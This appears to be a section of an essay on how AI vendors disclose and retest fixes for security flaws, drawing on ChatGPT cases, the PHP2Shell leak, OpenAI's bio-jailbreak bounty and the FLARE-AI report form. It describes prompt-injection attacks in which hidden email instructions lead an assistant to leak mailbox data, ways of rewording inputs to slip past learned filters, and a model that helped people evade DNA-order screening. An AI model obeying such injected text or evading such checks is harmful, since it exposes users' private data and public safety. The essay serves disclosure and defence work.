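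Web code also behaves much more consistently than a language model. Goyal reports that the version with the automatic preview worked three times in a separate account. By the earlier formula, three successes out of three give a 95% lower bound of 37% on the success rate (0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37). If the true rate were 37%, a researcher would need seven failures in a row before the probability of such a run without a fix fell below 5% (0.63^7 ≈ 0.04).

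This caution is excessive here because the researchers also knew why the attack worked. If the code doesn't check the sender, it will accept the preview's message every time. The same caution would be reasonable for a hidden instruction in an email.

Success still depended partly on chance, because the graph and the preview loaded independently and a message that arrived before MathLive was ready would have had no effect. When retesting, the researcher should therefore wait for the graph to appear before sending the message, to avoid mistaking bad timing for a fix. Two or three attempts should then be enough.

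The most important advantage is that a researcher can name the missing check and predict what it will stop. If the main page accepts keyboard messages only from approved senders, it will reject the preview's messages whatever HTML they contain. A filter on Maria's name offers no such assurance, because an attacker can disguise the name. Training a model to refuse an attack is even less certain, because neither the researcher nor OpenAI can point to a line of code that will block a reworded attack.

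A check on the sender can still contain a mistake. For example, it might accept any address that includes "chatgpt.com", so an attacker could pass it by using "chatgpt.com.example.net". But a researcher can look for that mistake in the code and test it directly.

### What remains hidden on OpenAI's servers

The code in the browser does not show what happened before the fix. Previews had existed since February, so attackers might have been able to use Check Point's popup for up to seven months, but Duggan notes that Check Point does not say when OpenAI set the permissions. Outsiders also cannot search OpenAI's records for shared chats that contained Parameter's attack, but OpenAI could, and it could warn anyone whose account had been affected.

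Some flaws in ordinary software are also entirely on the server. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one from March 2026 in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs programs. The sandbox was supposed to be isolated, but it had a hidden connection to the internet. With a single malicious prompt, an attacker could use the connection to collect a user's messages and uploaded files.

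After a fix, a researcher could retry the same connection and would probably get results as consistent as in a browser. But the settings that control the sandbox's network are on OpenAI's computers, so the researcher could confirm that one connection was closed without learning whether OpenAI had closed all of them or only the one in the report. A flaw with an ordinary cause is therefore easier to retest wherever it is, but outsiders can read the fix only if OpenAI sends them the code.

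The other case shows how little a reporter may be able to check. Uzonyi (2026) recounts in *URGENT* that ChatGPT gave him what appeared to be another person's medical information during normal use. His first report was closed as "Not reproducible". OpenAI later reviewed it internally, found a technical issue that had occurred "only in narrow conditions", and fixed it. The company rated the report P1, the same as Parameter's, and paid $2,000.

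Uzonyi believes the data belonged to a real user, and at one point he writes that OpenAI confirmed this. But his published report also contains a statement that OpenAI did not confirm it. A language model can invent a convincing medical record, so an outsider cannot tell from the reply whether the data was real. OpenAI could compare the text with its users' files, but Uzonyi does not know whether it did.

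Uzonyi suggests two possible causes. ChatGPT may have mixed up temporary data that it reuses to save computing time, or it may have searched another user's uploaded files. These faults would need fixes in different systems, and OpenAI did not share the details of its patch. Uzonyi could not usefully test for the flaw again because he didn't know what the "narrow conditions" were. Even three hundred normal replies might all fall outside those conditions, so his only evidence that the flaw is gone is OpenAI's statement.

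## Arguments for withholding and for publishing how a fix works

Uzonyi had only OpenAI's word that ChatGPT would no longer show him what looked like a stranger's medical record. Vendors can reveal more than that, but some details would help an attacker far more than others. Suppose a vendor has stopped Maria Lopez's assistant from leaking data through links in emails. It could publish the dates between which the assistant could leak data, the new rule (for example, that the assistant asks Maria before opening any link in an email), and the exact settings of any filter it has added to look for suspicious emails. The case for secrecy is very weak for the dates, moderate for the rule and strong for the settings.

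### Attackers read explanations too

Explaining a fix can save an attacker a lot of work. If the vendor reveals that the assistant no longer adds anything to a web address, the attacker can stop trying to disguise the added data and look for a way to use fixed addresses instead. Attackers have also become faster. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security company Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed.

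Hours mattered in October 2026, when details of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, leaked before the fix was out. Researchers and PHP's developers had been working on the flaws in private for about two months. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the leak came one day before the planned announcement. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the patches, and reports that mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out. Website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

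The operators were in danger until they installed the patch. The vendor of a hosted assistant can protect all users before publishing, so an explanation helps attackers only if the fix has a gap. The risk of a gap is a good reason to withhold the rule while the vendor is still testing it. It is a weaker reason afterwards, especially if anyone can work out the rule from a few harmless requests, as Radware apparently did before it built ZombieAgent.

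Secrecy can also leave users with bad information. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains that the leaked information was accurate about how serious the flaw was but wrong about most of the details people needed to respond. People kept sharing one setting as the solution, while nobody mentioned the stopgap that would have worked.

### Filters that learn from examples

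A rule about web addresses gives the same result every time. A learned filter is a model trained on examples of malicious and harmless emails, and it blocks any new email it scores above a threshold. Nobody writes down its exact criteria, and a reworded attack may score lower than the original. An attacker who could see the scores could reword an email step by step, keeping each change that lowered its score.

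Without the scores, the attacker has to guess. Suppose one rewording in a thousand gets past the filter, and the vendor suspends any account that triggers it ten times. The attacker then has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999^10) of succeeding before being suspended. If knowing the filter's triggers raises the success rate to one in five, that chance rises to about 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

These numbers are invented, but they show why a vendor might reasonably refuse to publish a threshold. They also show that secrecy has limits, since an attacker with a hundred accounts gets a thousand attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000) without any inside knowledge. Secrecy mainly delays attackers and gives the vendor a chance to notice someone making hundreds of strange attempts.

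The argument gives a vendor good reason to withhold scores, thresholds and training examples, but not to conceal that the filter exists or how often it fails. For example, a vendor could report that its filter had blocked 490 of 500 test attacks. This would show customers that the filter should not be their only protection, without revealing to attackers which ten got through.

### Other vendors with the same flaw

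Vendors often make the same mistakes. In 2023 the image leak affected several assistants, and their makers fixed it at different times. If the first vendor to fix such a flaw publishes a full explanation, it may help people attack users of assistants that still have the flaw.

But silence doesn't protect other vendors' users either, because those vendors may not know they have the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weaknesses. A better solution is to warn the other vendors privately, give them time to fix the flaw, and then publish. They might also fix it faster if they knew how the first vendor had done it.

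Private warnings can leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with fifty. In the PHP case, the secret came out in several places on the same day. Daubois lists an anonymous post, a screenshot of an attack tool and public confirmation by the security company watchTowr. PHP's developers had to release the patches a day early.

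### What customers need to know about the past

A fix doesn't undo any exposure that happened before it. If a hospital connected its staff's mailboxes to an assistant that could leak them, it may have to decide whether to warn its patients. To decide, it needs to know when the flaw was present, which features it affected, what data could have leaked and whether an attack would have left traces. None of this information helps an attacker get past the fix. Microsoft's audit-log flaw is the clearest example of why customers need it, because the old logs were still incomplete after the fix.

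A vendor might reply that it has searched its own records, found no theft and sees no point in alarming people. This argument has some merit, but the vendor can find only attacks it knows how to recognise. A customer may have other evidence of a theft, and legal duties the vendor cannot assess. A brief notice that customers can filter out, like Microsoft's entries for critical cloud flaws, would address most of the vendor's concern.

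This is the best argument for publishing, and it requires the vendor to reveal almost nothing about how the fix works.

### Who finds the gap first

Publishing the rule itself is riskier. It helps researchers find and report gaps in the fix, but attackers can use it to find the same gaps. Even when a researcher finds a gap first, users remain exposed until the vendor repairs the fix.

Suppose attackers would take an average of 200 days to find a gap without an explanation, and 100 days with one. If they are equally likely to succeed on any day, the chance that they find it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average. The table gives the chance that attackers find the gap after a researcher reports it but before the vendor repairs it. It uses the repair times of Parameter's flaw, which OpenAI fixed in eight days, and ZombieAgent, which took 81 days.

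| Time to repair | Rule kept secret (*m* = 200) | Rule published (*m* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 4% | 8% |
| 81 days | 33% | 56% |

The table leaves out the benefit of publishing. The researcher probably finds the gap sooner, which gives attackers less time to find it first. A vendor that repairs flaws within days gets this benefit with little risk, but the risk may well be too high for a vendor that needs months. A slow vendor therefore has a reason to keep its fixes secret, though secrecy also reduces the pressure on it to become faster.

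The vendor can avoid most of this trade-off by explaining the rule privately to the researcher who reported the flaw.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies capture equipment and bribe clerks, and an army can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole system. The army can also measure how much protection a key provides. A random 128-bit key, for example, has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try.

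Piao and colleagues note that critics have accused AI vendors of "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing the design. The criticism fits url_safe fairly well, because its approval of Microsoft's storage domain was harmless only until somebody noticed it. OpenAI's later link rule comes closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal, because an address with Maria's name added to it will normally be missing from the public index, whether or not the attacker knows about the index.

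The principle is harder to apply to a learned filter. If a vendor published everything except the filter's internal numbers, those numbers would be a worse key than a cipher's. A good key is random and easy to replace, and an enemy who watches the cipher in use learns nothing helpful about the key. The filter's numbers come from training, which takes time and money to repeat, and a retrained filter may have many of the same blind spots. An attacker also learns a little about the filter from each email it blocks or lets through, so the filter becomes less secret with use.

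The vendor can still use the principle when designing its product, by asking what an attacker could do with a complete copy of the filter. If the attacker could empty Maria's mailbox, the vendor needs another barrier that doesn't depend on secrecy, such as a restriction on addresses. It then makes sense to keep the filter secret as an additional protection.

A vendor can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing how its system works, as long as the system would stay secure if those details became public. But outsiders then have trouble telling it apart from a system that depends on secrecy.

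### OpenAI's biosecurity bounties

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a single piece of text could help someone cause a catastrophe. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, one prompt that makes the model answer every question in a set about biological and chemical dangers. Later rounds for GPT-5, with ten questions, and GPT-5.5, with five, each had a top reward of $25,000. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

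Testers either apply or are invited. For the GPT-5 round, OpenAI drew up a list of vetted testers and also reviewed new applicants. The non-disclosure agreement for that round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and the 2026 programme also requires one.

These terms make sense here, though they would be excessive for a data leak. A universal jailbreak would work for anyone who pasted it into a chat, and the model's answers could be dangerous in themselves. The possible victims include people who have never used ChatGPT, and a later fix by the vendor would not undo a harm such as an epidemic. The main argument for publishing is also much weaker, because a jailbreak takes no private data from customers and leaves them no past leak to investigate.

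The public can learn from OpenAI's announcements which models are in scope, how many questions a prompt must defeat, what OpenAI pays and roughly who may take part. The July 2026 announcement gives no results, such as how many people had tried, whether anyone had won the top reward or what OpenAI had changed in response. Readers can't infer much from the higher reward either. OpenAI may have doubled it because its safeguards had become harder to beat, because it considered the newer models more dangerous or because too few people had applied.

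Even a list of winners would be hard to interpret. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, and the questions are independent, it works on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10) and on all five about 33% of the time (0.8^5). A win in the later, five-question round would not necessarily mean that the safeguards had got worse.

OpenAI could publish some figures without helping an attacker, such as the number of testers, the hours they spent, the number of successful prompts and the time taken to block each one. If a hundred testers had all failed, the formula given earlier for a run of failures would put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the chance that another tester of similar skill would succeed. Without such figures, a tester who thinks a fix is weak may be the only outsider who could warn the public, and the agreement forbids testers from doing so.

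### Who gains from secrecy and from publicity

The people who make these arguments often have something to sell or protect. Radware launched a security product within weeks of publishing its ZombieAgent report, and alarming reports are good advertising for such products. But security companies can also profit from information that others don't yet have. Chainguard supplies companies with secured versions of open-source software. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology industry, describes an arrangement that gives Chainguard's customers some fixes before the public gets them.

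In the PHP case, Chainguard shipped the fixes before the agreed embargo on disclosure ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that the reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong. The attack attempts that Arghire dates to October 17 partly support Lorenc's argument, but they don't show what Chainguard knew when it acted. An early patch protects the customers who receive it but can expose everyone else, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

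Vendors have commercial reasons to prefer silence. Explaining a fix in detail also reveals what was wrong, which may worry customers or give a competitor's sales staff something to quote. A vendor that explains its flaws can look less safe than a rival that fixes them silently. Engineers may sincerely believe that secrecy protects users, and they may often be right, but their employer benefits from secrecy even when it doesn't protect users.

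When a vendor withholds a fact, it helps to ask whether an attacker could use it. An attacker could use a filter's threshold but not the date a leak began, so a vendor that withholds the date probably has some reason other than security. Readers can also discount a security company's forecasts of disaster and still trust a demonstration that the vendor or a bounty platform has reproduced.

### Between silence and full publication

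Vendors can choose among several compromises, and some of them are cheap.

The simplest approach is to publish what a countermeasure guarantees and keep its thresholds private. Maria can test a promise like "The assistant will ask you before it opens a link in an email" in a minute. But a vendor may word the promise so narrowly that it doesn't cover the most likely bypass. A learned filter can't be guaranteed to catch every attack, so the vendor could publish the rate at which it misses them, along with the date and a general description of the test.

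A vendor could also ask the reporter to test the fix before closing the report, as OpenAI could have done with ShadowLeak. Some reporters will be too busy, and others will try only variants of their own idea. The vendor could set a time limit, such as two weeks, so that an unresponsive reporter doesn't delay closing the report.

An independent tester can check things a reporter cannot, and can publish the result even when the details are dangerous. For example, SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Even with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, earlier models had refused every request, but the new one refused only 2.1%.

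SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. With the filters off, the updated model refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its findings on December 2. The public learned that one layer of protection had been almost useless for this task, that OpenAI had changed it, and that someone outside the company had checked the change, without learning how to evade the DNA checks.

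The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so ordinary users could not have exploited the weakness directly. SecureBio still considers the repair important because an attacker may get past the filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. The evidence for the repair comes from the test that exposed the problem, so it is weaker for other kinds of request. SecureBio also needs OpenAI's cooperation to see an unreleased model, although it kept control of its own methods.

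Delaying publication makes sense when other vendors need time to make repairs. For a hosted assistant, the delay only has to last until the vendor has finished its own tests and the other vendors have made their repairs. Agreeing on a date in advance is better than promising to publish "when it is safe", because outsiders can tell when the vendor has missed a date.

A CVE entry could put much of this information in one place. For Maria's assistant, it might read: "From March 3 to June 20, hidden instructions in emails could make the assistant send mailbox contents to an outside server. The assistant now asks before opening links in emails. The reporter retested the fix on June 27." A customer could search old records for those dates and test the new behaviour the same day. An attacker would learn of a rule to work around, but anyone who uses the assistant can already see that rule when it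 asks before opening a link.

### FLARE-AI and shared reports

At present, a private warning to other vendors usually comes from the researcher. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the information they collect varies widely. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who handle reports consider this critical for deciding what to deal with first.

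The researchers built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This draws on earlier proposals, including a 2024 proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee to extend coordinated disclosure to AI flaws beyond security. Piao and colleagues describe other calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay reports along the supply chain, for example from a model's developer to companies that build products with it.

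Reporters using FLARE-AI first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, their answers determine which questions come next. A short report needs six fields, and a thorough one can have up to 30.

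FLARE-AI produces a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can keep it or send it to any of dozens of AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and public databases. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI adds the relevant recipients to the list. By default, the system doesn't store the report on its own server.

To develop the form, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Bugcrowd and HackerOne. The team asked the security researchers among them to use early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The trial turned up ambiguous terms and questions without an "unknown" option, which the team then corrected. This is useful evidence about whether people can fill in the form, but the team has yet to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage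 or better coordination.

If FLARE-AI works, it will weaken the argument that explaining a fix endangers other vendors' users, since those vendors could receive the report at the same time as the first vendor. More people would also see the report's details. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor that receives a report through FLARE-AI can still fix the flaw silently.

### OpenAI's plan for flaws in other people's software

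OpenAI took part in the PHP work from the start. The security company Calif had found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model in August 2026, under a programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, considers the process a model of cooperation in some ways, until it broke down at the end. On October 21, the day the patches were released, OpenAI described the work in *Patch the Planet* and proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026) summarises the stages in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. The proposed process differs considerably from how OpenAI has handled reports about ChatGPT.

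| OpenAI's plan for other people's software | OpenAI's handling of reports about ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw, build a fix and use advanced models to search for bypasses and variants | OpenAI may have searched for variants of ShadowLeak, but Radware found one within eight weeks of the fix |
| Give some affected organisations a head start | Customers have no patch to prepare for |
| Involve government agencies | Radware's timelines mention none |
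| Inform more distributors, providers and operators once the plans are firm | Unnecessary for installing a server-side fix |
| Publish guidance after the patch and keep helping operators | OpenAI gave a general statement about ShadowLeak, and explained its link rule four months later |

Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw early. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only the information its job requires, which may be anything from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit.

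Part of the difference is reasonable, because ChatGPT's customers have nothing to install. But a company that connected its mailboxes to ChatGPT may still need help working out what happened before the fix. The traces of an attack like ShadowLeak are in OpenAI's logs, so the company depends on OpenAI even more than a website operator depends on PHP's developers.

OpenAI could also search for bypasses of its own fixes and tell the reporter what it had tried, and it has the means to do so. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published by OpenAI on November 4, 2026, reports that an automated system validated and generated patches for 948 flaws in Linux in one run for $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per flaw, compared with a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT. Finding ways around a learned filter is a different task and may cost more, but even a few thousand dollars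 would have been a small price for finding ZombieAgent before Radware did.

OpenAI has asked developers, researchers and operators how long disclosure periods should last and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks.

OpenAI has been more decisive about its own rights when it reports a flaw. In June 2025, its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* introduced a policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software. Under the September 2025 version, OpenAI may publish without the vendor's consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has not acted with "appropriate diligence", or the two sides disagree materially about the flaw's severity or the patch.

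OpenAI generally doesn't take part in other companies' bounty programmes, so it avoids the confidentiality rules that often come with them. Researchers who report ChatGPT flaws through Bugcrowd are bound by such rules.
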